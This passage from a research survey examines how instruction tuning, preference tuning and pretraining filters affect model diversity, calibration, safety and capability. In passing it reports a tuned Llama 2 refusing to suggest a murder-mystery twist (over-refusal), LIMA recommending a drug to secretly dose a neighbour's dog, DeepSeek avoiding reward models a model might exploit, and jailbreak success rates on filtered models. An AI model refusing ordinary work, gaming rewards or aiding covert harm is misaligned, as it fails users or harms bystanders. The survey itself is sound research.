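| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

The base model did best in every column but still fell well short of random play. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which is another human habit.

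This is a harsh test, since a real opponent can't read a model's probabilities and a simple program can pick moves at random. West and Potts think unpredictability could still matter for AI agents that bargain for users. They also point out that being bad at such games may make a model safer, because the settings that reward unpredictability are competitive and sometimes deceptive.

### Original poems and pleasant ones

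To test creativity, West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. They held three contests on each topic, one for originality, one for pleasantness and one for readers' preference. Each contest included five poems each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full, and paid readers chose between two poems at a time.

The base model won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. Its winning coffee poem was about adenosine and neurotransmitters. By contrast, three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems opened with the same line, and all five of its sleep poems began with "Softly".

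Readers' preference rankings correlated modestly with their rankings for pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with those for originality (−0.08). The base model won one of the four preference contests, but its poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models. An editor who can read many poems and keep the most striking one might therefore do better with a base model, while someone who wants a single agreeable poem would usually do better with a tuned one. The experiment covered only four topics, but it suggests how preference tuning could make writing blander even when raters report their tastes accurately.

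### Measuring variety against quality

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, compared the variety and quality of answers from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers from each model to each of a set of open-ended requests from WildChat. To measure variety, they grouped answers that meant the same thing and counted the groups. The base model averaged 8.13 groups and the tuned model 2.58. They measured quality with a reward model, which gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28 and the tuned model's 7.62.

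Comparing 5.95 with 3.15 does not show whether tuning gains more than it loses, because a reward score has no natural zero. Adding a constant to every score would change the ratio without changing the answers. The reward score may also favour the tuned model, because it is close to what preference tuning optimises. The count of groups may favour the base model, because an answer that misses the point can still form a new group.

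Wang and colleagues propose using both models to write each answer. Their method, BACo, works through the answer a token at a time. In its best version:

1. If the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, the base model writes the next token if its own top choice has a probability below a set threshold, which suggests that several continuations are reasonable.
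3. In all other cases the tuned model writes.

The method switches models only between words. Raising the threshold increases the share of the text that the base model generates, so a user can choose how much variety to allow. If the threshold is too high, answers tend to stop early.

To compare methods, Wang and colleagues plotted variety against quality at different settings and measured the area under each curve. BACo scored 0.403 on average across three kinds of task and 22 pairs of measures. The next best method, which inserts some of the tuned model's tokens into a base model's text, scored 0.261. Combining two tuned models in the same way as BACo achieved very little, so the base model seems to supply something that tuned models lack.

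Four expert annotators also preferred BACo to the tuned model alone. On one set of requests, they rated BACo's quality at 4.04 out of 5 and the tuned model's at 2.83. On the other, the ratings were 3.83 and 3.44. They found BACo's answers more varied in 79 and 64 per cent of comparisons, respectively. The reward model had scored the two about equally, at just under 6, so its scores didn't reflect a difference that people noticed. However, the tuned model averaged 7.62 in the earlier trial, so the annotators may not have seen it at its best.

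### Simulated people

Variety also matters to people who use models to imitate a population, such as marketers inventing customers. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 each create 100 customers and write their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

The customers the chat model generated were nearly all women aged 28 to 35. They came from three countries, had six of the 16 personality types in a popular test, and almost all loved the coffee machine. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70, covered all 16 types, and included some who disliked the product. But about 80 per cent of them were men, so they were still not a representative sample. Mohammadi attributes the difference between the models to RLHF, although the chat model had also been through instruction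 tuning.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, come closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning because they mostly compared instruction-tuned with preference-tuned models of the same size. They asked simulated people which colour they associated with each of 199 words, and which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. They then estimated whether the answers varied because the simulated people differed from one another or only because everyone's answers were random in the same way.

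Preference tuning generally reduced these differences, except in some models built on Google's Gemma. The reduction was small. On the colour task, it averaged about half a point, while real people scored 15.8 and every model scored well below that. The study can't show how a base model would have done, because the only one tested gave too many invalid answers to include.

### Confidence after tuning

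Tuning can also affect calibration. GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before tuning and much less closely afterwards.

Preference tuning can make a model's probabilities less accurate even when the raters are good. Suppose a model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent, and these match each answer's true chance of being right. If developers reward correct answers, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. By the formula for ideal preference tuning, with β at 0.1, the model will then give answer A 92 per cent of the time, though A is still right only 60 per cent of the time. This doesn't hurt a user who just wants the best guess, but it makes the probabilities less reliable for a company that uses them to decide when a person should check an answer.

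*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a more extreme mismatch. When asked to choose evenly among several options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. In some cases the favoured option was over a million times as likely as another, and even at a temperature of 2 the odds would be about 1,100 to one. Yet the models could describe the correct probabilities in words, so in these cases tuning had not erased the information, even though the token probabilities no longer reflected it.

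### Which stage narrows the answers

In forum discussions about AI safety, some critics of RLHF have argued that it distorts a base model's picture of the world and cited the loss of variety as a sign of this. One reply is that almost all the differences they describe come from supervised fine-tuning (instruction tuning). On this view, the loss of variety is real but intended, and nobody has explained why imitating human demonstrators should be less safe than imitating web pages. If the reply is right, dropping preference comparisons would do little to restore variety.

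In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
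|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Instruction tuning caused most of the loss of variety in both Think and Instruct, which supports the forum reply. But DPO removed almost a quarter of the base model's variety from Instruct. It removed little from Think, probably because Think had little variety left by then.

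The source of the example answers seems to affect how varied a model's own answers are. Two related models wrote Think's examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the instruction-tuned version of Think, and further training on the broader examples restored some of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that instruction tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. Some models start out more varied than the people or texts they are supposed to match, and training on suitable examples can correct both too little and too much variety.

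In West and Potts's study, the stage that accounts for most of the fall from the base model to Tulu-DPO also differs between games. Instruction tuning accounts for more than half of it in hide and seek, while DPO accounts for at least two thirds in rock, paper, scissors.

Raters' tastes are another possible cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically favour familiar text, and report finding this bias in preference datasets. If raters give each answer a bonus proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the base model, ideal preference tuning raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, then rescales them to sum to 1. With a power of 5, if two equally good story openings start at 60 and 40 per cent, the more familiar one ends up at 88 per cent. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't solve this, because a perfectly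 accurate reward model would learn the bias too.

Olmo 3 can't be used to measure the size of this effect, because AI models supplied its preference judgements. But its results show that a model can lose much of its variety before any comparisons take place, so raters' preference for familiar text can't fully explain the loss.

### What disappears along with the variety

Some of the variety that tuning removes consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss again among correct answers only. On a coding test called HumanEval, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained, so tuning had mostly removed wrong answers. On a test of following explicit instructions, 83 per cent remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike.

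Variety and the judge's preference conflicted most in creative writing. Stories from Think and Instruct had about 63 per cent less variety in meaning than the base model's, yet an AI judge preferred them more than 97 per cent of the time. Think's wording was more varied than the base model's, but its stories were more alike. A reader would probably be pleased with one story and might notice the sameness only after reading several.

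RL-Zero, which skips both instruction tuning and preference tuning, kept nearly all its variety but lacked much of the quality of Instruct and Think. Its versions answered 50 to 61 per cent of school maths problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 80 per cent for Instruct and 93 per cent for Think. Its stories were about as good as the base model's.

### Ways to recover variety

The loss of variety is a weaker reason to avoid tuning if prompts or sampling methods can restore it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that these methods aren't enough and called for changes to training. It described language models' answers to open-ended requests as so alike that they threaten human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into just two groups.

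Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results using several methods and did not find the two groups with any of them. They also object that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. Any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe. Much of the reported similarity arose because the answers were to the same request, though some remained after accounting for this. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The paper leaves open whether the wider problem is real.

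Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompting method in which the user asks a model for several possible answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. The method needs no further training, and it relies on models often being better at describing a range of answers than at sampling from it.

Prompting is less dependable when the probabilities have to be exact. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that rewording the request didn't reliably remove the bias from models' simulated coin flips. It then had the model propose a flip and decide whether to accept or reject it, so that the accepted flips would match the intended odds. This method cut the average error score for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 19.8 to 6.1. An ordinary random number generator is still a simpler way to simulate a coin flip.

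Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone. In their experiment, they stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning before answering, which lowered accuracy and didn't restore variety. That result doesn't rule out other methods. BACo, for example, recovered a good deal of variety without retraining, although it needs access to the base model.

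Developers can also change the tuning. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods. DivPO selects preference pairs to keep good but rare answers, Spectrum Tuning trains on many different valid answers, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. All three still rely on someone's judgement of what makes an answer good.

### Allowing many attempts

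A related argument for base models concerns reinforcement learning on maths and coding answers that a program can check. That training uses no preference comparisons, so the results are about a different method from the one critics of human raters want to drop.

As Karouzos and colleagues recount, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models outperform models trained this way when both have a large number of attempts at each problem. The arithmetic explains how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability c on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

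1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem in only 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A tuned model may solve most problems on the first attempt but have almost no chance on a few, because training made it stop using the approach that would have worked. More attempts help it very little on those few problems.

The Olmo 3 results show a milder version of this. On the school maths problems, Think was right 93 per cent of the time on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model. With 16 attempts, every version solved between 94 and 97 per cent of the problems at least once. The base model could already solve nearly all the problems, and tuning mainly made it more likely to solve them on the first attempt.

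How much this helps a user depends on whether they can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A programmer can run each answer against a good set of test cases, but a student with 16 different answers to a maths problem can't tell which is right. A correct number also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, since a model with enough attempts will sometimes reach it through faulty steps.

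When no checker is available, researchers often take the model's most frequent answer instead. This raised the base model's maths score by 24 points, to about 80 per cent, which was still below Think's score from a single attempt. Think gained only 0.4 points because its 16 answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate, because that answer tended to be the misconception.

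## Experiments that tune on curated examples without preference judgements

If a small set of good examples can turn a base model into a good assistant, developers may not need preference comparisons. The experiments in this section test that idea with instruction-tuned models and with base models that see examples in the prompt. None of the experiments changes the pretraining text or uses an uncensored model.

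### LIMA's thousand examples

The best-known attempt is Meta's *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tuned the 65-billion-parameter base version of the first Llama on exactly 1,000 requests with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. It used no reward model and no pairs of better and worse answers.

Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. From Stack Exchange, they took high-scoring questions and the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. They picked the Reddit examples by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes. The answers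 they wrote themselves kept a uniform tone and usually acknowledged the question first. Thirteen of the requests were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the answers to those partly or fully refused and explained why.

A Stack Exchange score tallies readers' votes, so LIMA depended on people's judgements of which answers were better. Zhou and colleagues used those judgements to choose examples, much as a filter does, and never trained the model on a rejected answer.

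They then collected 300 new requests and asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's answers with those of other models. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 per cent of cases against GPT-4, 46 per cent against Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model tuned from the same Llama base on 52,000 examples. The results were impressive for 2023, but the commercial systems started from other base models. A direct test of preference tuning would compare LIMA with a preference-tuned version of LIMA, which Zhou and colleagues didn't make.

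LIMA's safety results were weaker. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, yet it recommended a drug to a user who planned to secretly dose a neighbour's barking dog. The sample is tiny, and 13 training examples are very few to learn caution from. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that good examples take a lot of effort to write.

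The LIMA paper also tested what made the examples work by tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama on different sets and having ChatGPT grade the answers on a six-point scale. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Increasing the number of filtered examples up to 16-fold made no difference. In a separate test on the LIMA model itself, adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45 to 76 per cent.

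Selecting examples by length alone may work even better than careful curation. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 consistently judged the resulting models better than ones tuned on carefully selected examples, including LIMA's. AI judges tend to rate long answers higher, which may explain part of this result. Still, it casts doubt on how much LIMA's performance depended on careful curation.

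### Putting the examples in the prompt

Lin and colleagues, whose question about the smallest breed of dog appeared earlier, tested whether a base model needs any tuning at all. They began by measuring how far tuning changes a model's choice of words:

1. They gave the tuned model a question and recorded its answer, always taking its most likely token.
2. At each position in that answer, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point.
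3. They noted how highly the base model ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen next.

Across 1,000 questions, the tuned model's token was also the base model's top choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent. The shared tokens included most of the facts in the answer about dogs. Where the models differed most, the tuned model's tokens mostly concerned style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". The differences shrank as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in two pairs of models where the tuned version had only been instruction-tuned.

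These percentages can make the effect of tuning look smaller than it is. In an answer of 200 tokens, the base model's top choice would differ from the tuned model's about 45 times, and each different token could change the rest of the answer. The test doesn't capture this, because the base model always predicts the next token from the tuned model's text. A single word such as "cannot" can also determine whether the user gets any help.

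Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed prompt, called URIAL, to get a base model to answer in the same style. It contains general instructions and three sample questions with answers, 1,011 tokens in total. One answer lists sources of renewable energy, and another is written in the voice of a detective questioning a suspect. In the third, the assistant declines to help a user hurt a friend but offers sympathy and other suggestions. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average grades out of 5.

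| Base model | Base model with a simple template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (instruction tuning) |
| Llama 2, 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

With the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt did slightly better than the companies' own tuning. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, URIAL still trailed the RLHF version, mostly in safety, where it scored 4.29 against 5.00. Using eight examples instead of three raised the safety grade to 4.97 but lowered the other five grades.

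Lin and colleagues also describe cases where tuning did harm. The output of Mistral's base model with URIAL correctly stated that Facebook had changed its corporate name to Meta, while the tuned version's output denied the change. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. These are individual examples, but they fit the measured losses of recall and the complaints about over-refusal described earlier.

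URIAL does no preference tuning itself, but it draws on models that were preference-tuned. Lin and colleagues modelled the sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and adapted the general instructions from Llama 2's chat version. They suspect that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from its reward model. The models used as judges were also preference-tuned, although their judgements matched human comparisons 87.8 per cent of the time.

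### Style and knowledge

LIMA and URIAL are the main evidence for what Zhou and colleagues called the superficial alignment hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to people. If that is right, a few good examples should be enough to align a model.

Later experiments suggest that a few curated examples are enough to teach a model style but not reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), models learned the right format for maths answers from only 100 examples, but the answers were still wrong. The models' reasoning kept improving as the number of examples grew.

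*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of what a model learns in tuning and adds only that part to the base model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the toxicity score from 0.77 to zero. It also raised the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 34 to 66 per cent, and accuracy on school maths problems from 4 to 14 per cent, but the fully tuned model scored higher on both tests. Superficial changes therefore seem to be enough for politeness and refusals, but not for everything else that tuning improves.

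Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so critics could treat any improvement from longer tuning as a refutation. It proposes measuring the information needed to adapt a pretrained model to a task, and finds that this is often only kilobytes. For comparison, URIAL's 671-word prompt is roughly four kilobytes as plain text.

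On this definition, tuning could greatly improve a model's maths and still be superficial, if a small amount of information was enough to bring out an ability the model already had. Even then, a developer would have to decide where to get that information, and comparisons between answers might supply it more effectively than examples.

### Scores before and after preference tuning

Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 provide more direct evidence because the Allen Institute for AI published scores after each stage. Each cell in the table shows the score after instruction tuning, followed by the score after DPO. The Olmo figures are for the Instruct models and come from Ettinger and colleagues. The others come from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*.

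| Test | Olmo 3, 7B | Olmo 3.1, 32B | Tulu 3, 8B | Tulu 3, 70B | Tulu 3, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 | 65.9 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 16.5 → 20.7 | 23.7 → 28.5 | 29.3 → 29.3 | 48.6 → 46.3 | 55.7 → 55.4 |
| TruthfulQA | not reported | not reported | 46.8 → 56.1 | 55.7 → 67.9 | not reported |
| MATH (maths problems) | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
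| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
| Safety (average of several tests) | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 87.7 → 85.5 |

Chat quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, improved most, by 19 to 28 points in every model. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers the tested model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. DPO trains for something close to this, especially when another language model picked the preferred answers, so some of this gain may reflect preferences that the two language models share.

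The gains in maths and TruthfulQA are harder to explain that way, because those tests have right answers. Exam scores rose by 2 to 4 points, while recall of facts improved in Olmo and stayed level or fell in Tulu. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required number of paragraphs, and only the smallest Tulu model gained much on it. The other changes were under 3 points, and some were small enough to be noise.

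Safety scores fell by 2 to 6 points in four of the five models. These models already scored high after instruction tuning, so developers who stopped there would have lost a lot of chat quality but no safety as measured by these tests.

Ettinger and colleagues have some evidence that extra training on good examples would not have matched the gains from DPO. Olmo 3 Think got worse when they continued its instruction tuning on answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, but it improved on many tests when they paired the same kind of answers with bad ones from the smallest Qwen 3 and used DPO. On a 2025 mathematics competition, for example, the 32-billion-parameter Think's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 per cent. The model had apparently learned what it could from imitation but could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers.

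The rejected answers have to be clearly worse for this to work. An early 7-billion-parameter Instruct model averaged 51.9 over nine tests before DPO. GPT-judged pairs taken mostly from strong models raised the average to 55.4. Including weaker models and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4, and adding pairs from the large and small Qwen models raised it to 60.4. Chat scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

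The results support training on comparisons. But none of these judgements came from human raters, so the results don't show that ordinary people's preferences would have produced the same gains.

After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter Think model underwent a long run of reinforcement learning, largely with automatic checks. This raised its score on IFBench, a harder test of explicit instructions, from 34.4 to 68.1, whereas DPO had slightly lowered it. The safety score rose from 65.3 to 83.6, but the chat score fell from 78.6 to 69.1, the same as after instruction tuning. Developers who care mainly about following precise instructions may therefore gain more from checkable rewards than from preferences.

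Some weaknesses are already present after instruction tuning and persist through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how Olmo 3 evaluates sources, on a scale where zero means that the model treats sound and unsound sources alike. For fabricated statistics, Olmo 3 scored 0.02 after instruction tuning, 0.02 after preference tuning with DPO, and 0.06 after the last round of reinforcement learning.

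### Where the example answers come from

The scores after instruction tuning don't show how well these models would do without any preferences, because preference-tuned models wrote many of the example answers. For Tulu 3, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write solutions to about 220,000 maths problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 35,000 Python programs. They took another 100,000 prompts from people's conversations with GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chat and safety answers for Olmo 3 Think. These developers passed on the effects of earlier preference tuning through their examples, as Hartford did by reusing ChatGPT's answers. LIMA is better evidence because people wrote most of its answers, but it was less safe and less reliable than the commercial systems of its time.

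The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using no example answers after pretraining. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for writing its reasoning in a set format, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because the model might have found ways to exploit them. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. But its writing was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek developed the full R1 model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with thousands of readable, conversational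 examples of reasoning, some of which were R1-Zero outputs corrected by human annotators, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). It then rewarded the model for keeping to one language, added instruction tuning that included general writing, and finished with reinforcement learning aimed at human preferences for helpful and harmless answers.

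## Experiments that remove unwanted text before pretraining

Developers can also try to prevent bad behaviour by filtering a model's pretraining text. They may want to stop the model from learning dangerous knowledge, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon, or bad conduct, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. Tice and colleagues, who filtered out discussion of AI systems, were also concerned with conduct.

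Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge than against bad conduct. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can look for, while bad conduct doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any kind of text, including fiction.

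The experiments below use base models trained on cleaned data, some of which then went through instruction tuning or DPO. None of the experiments use uncensored models.

### How filters decide, and what they get wrong

The simplest filters follow fixed rules. The original version of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Such a rule can remove medical pages along with pornographic ones, so many developers use a trained classifier instead.

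Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested two common classifiers. One scores quality by how closely a document resembles Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. The other is Perspective API, an abusive-language detector also used in earlier experiments. It was trained on online forum comments that people had labelled for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. It scores each document from 0 to 1, and its documentation recommends a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9. On C4, a threshold of 0.9 removes 5 per cent of the text and one of 0.3 removes 39 per cent.

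No classifier threshold removes all the unwanted text and nothing else. Suppose 100 documents out of 10,000 are harmful, and a classifier flags 90 of them along with 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 585 documents, of which only about 15 per cent are harmful, and misses the other 10 harmful ones. A lower threshold would catch some of those 10 but would also remove more harmless text.

The errors also follow patterns. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores tended to have better quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. This is probably because books are well edited but contain more swearing and sex than most web pages. Medical papers, computer code and academic writing scored low on quality, so a strict quality filter could remove a lot of useful specialist text.

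Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic, and its scores reflect the norms of the people who labelled its examples. Text by or about minorities is at particular risk. If many of the labelled comments that mention Muslims or gay people are abusive, a classifier may treat those words as signs of abuse. It may also score a dialect as toxic if the labellers found it rude. A filter would then remove harmless text by or about these groups, and the model would learn less about them. O'Brien and colleagues cite several 2021 studies of cultural biases in content moderation, including one led by Xu and one led by Welbl.

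### Quality filters and toxicity filters

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. For each test, they then trained every model further in the same way, so any consistent difference between models came from the pretraining text. The table compares average question-answering scores with those of a model pretrained on all of C4.

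| What the filter removed | Text kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality text, light filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest-quality text, medium filter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Lowest-quality text, heavy filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic text, light filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic text, medium filter | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic text, heavy filter | 61% | −2.7% |
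| Least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |

Quality filtering helped even when it removed more than half the text, though it lowered scores on questions about books. Toxicity filtering mostly lowered scores. Longpre and colleagues suggest this may be because less text remained, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a quality filter that kept 73 per cent of the text raised scores.

The toxicity filters reduced toxic output, but they also made models worse at recognising toxic text, even though every model was trained for that task after pretraining. The models that recognised toxicity best had been pretrained on text with the least toxic pages removed. A company building a model to moderate a forum may therefore need toxic text that the maker of a chat assistant would rather remove.

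Quality filtering had the opposite drawback of making models more likely to produce toxic text. Removing books from the Pile made output less toxic but lowered test scores, while removing Wikipedia made output more toxic. "Well-chosen text" can therefore mean different things, because text that makes a model more knowledgeable may also make its output more toxic.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

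If a model that has read little toxic text is worse at recognising toxicity, it may also be harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) with Olmo-1B, an early and much smaller relative of Olmo 3. They pretrained it on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0 to 25 per cent of the text, in steps of 5 points.

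The researchers then tried several ways of making all the models, including the clean one, less toxic. They told the models in the prompt to be respectful. They also tested instruction tuning, DPO and steering, which, as the model writes, shifts some of its internal numbers away from a pattern associated with toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, where lower is better.

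| Correction | ToxiGen prompts: clean model | ToxiGen prompts: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean model | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
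| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Adding 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic. After every kind of correction, however, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained only on clean text, by about 2 points after instruction tuning and 11 to 17 points after DPO. In this experiment, training on clean text followed by instruction tuning therefore produced a more toxic model than including some toxic text and using preference tuning.

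As a side effect, strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 8.2 on ToxiGen and 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts. With strong steering, the clean model had a loss of 2.88 and scored 19.8 and 13.3. The 4chan model was therefore much less toxic on ToxiGen and about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

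Li and colleagues explain the results by how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

where each v is a concept's direction, written as a vector of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity has a direction largely of its own, a correction can suppress it without disturbing much else.

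They first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 concepts into four dimensions. A concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as they added examples of it. In Olmo-1B, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual parts of the model. The classifiers were more accurate in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the clean one. The average difference was only about one percentage point, but classifiers for more of the parts reached high accuracy, and steering uses those parts. This supports the explanation for steering, but it is less clear that the same mechanism explains the DPO results.

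The evidence on attacks is weaker. Without steering, attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time against the clean model and 82 per cent against the model trained on 10 per cent 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates were 46 and 38.5 per cent. The test used only 200 harmful requests, so chance could explain a gap of that size. But in experiments for SafeLM, another model trained on cleaned text, training on only the safest text also raised the attack success rate.

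These experiments don't establish 10 per cent as the share of 4chan text a developer should use, because the models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what Olmo 3 used. Steering also became less effective when the share rose above 10 per cent, and Li and colleagues advise against using 25 per cent.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, including 50 billion in midtraining, and did no separate instruction tuning afterwards.

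Their full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents on risky subjects. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents pass this check and stay in the data.
2. A classifier scores the remaining documents and removes those that it rates as dangerous.

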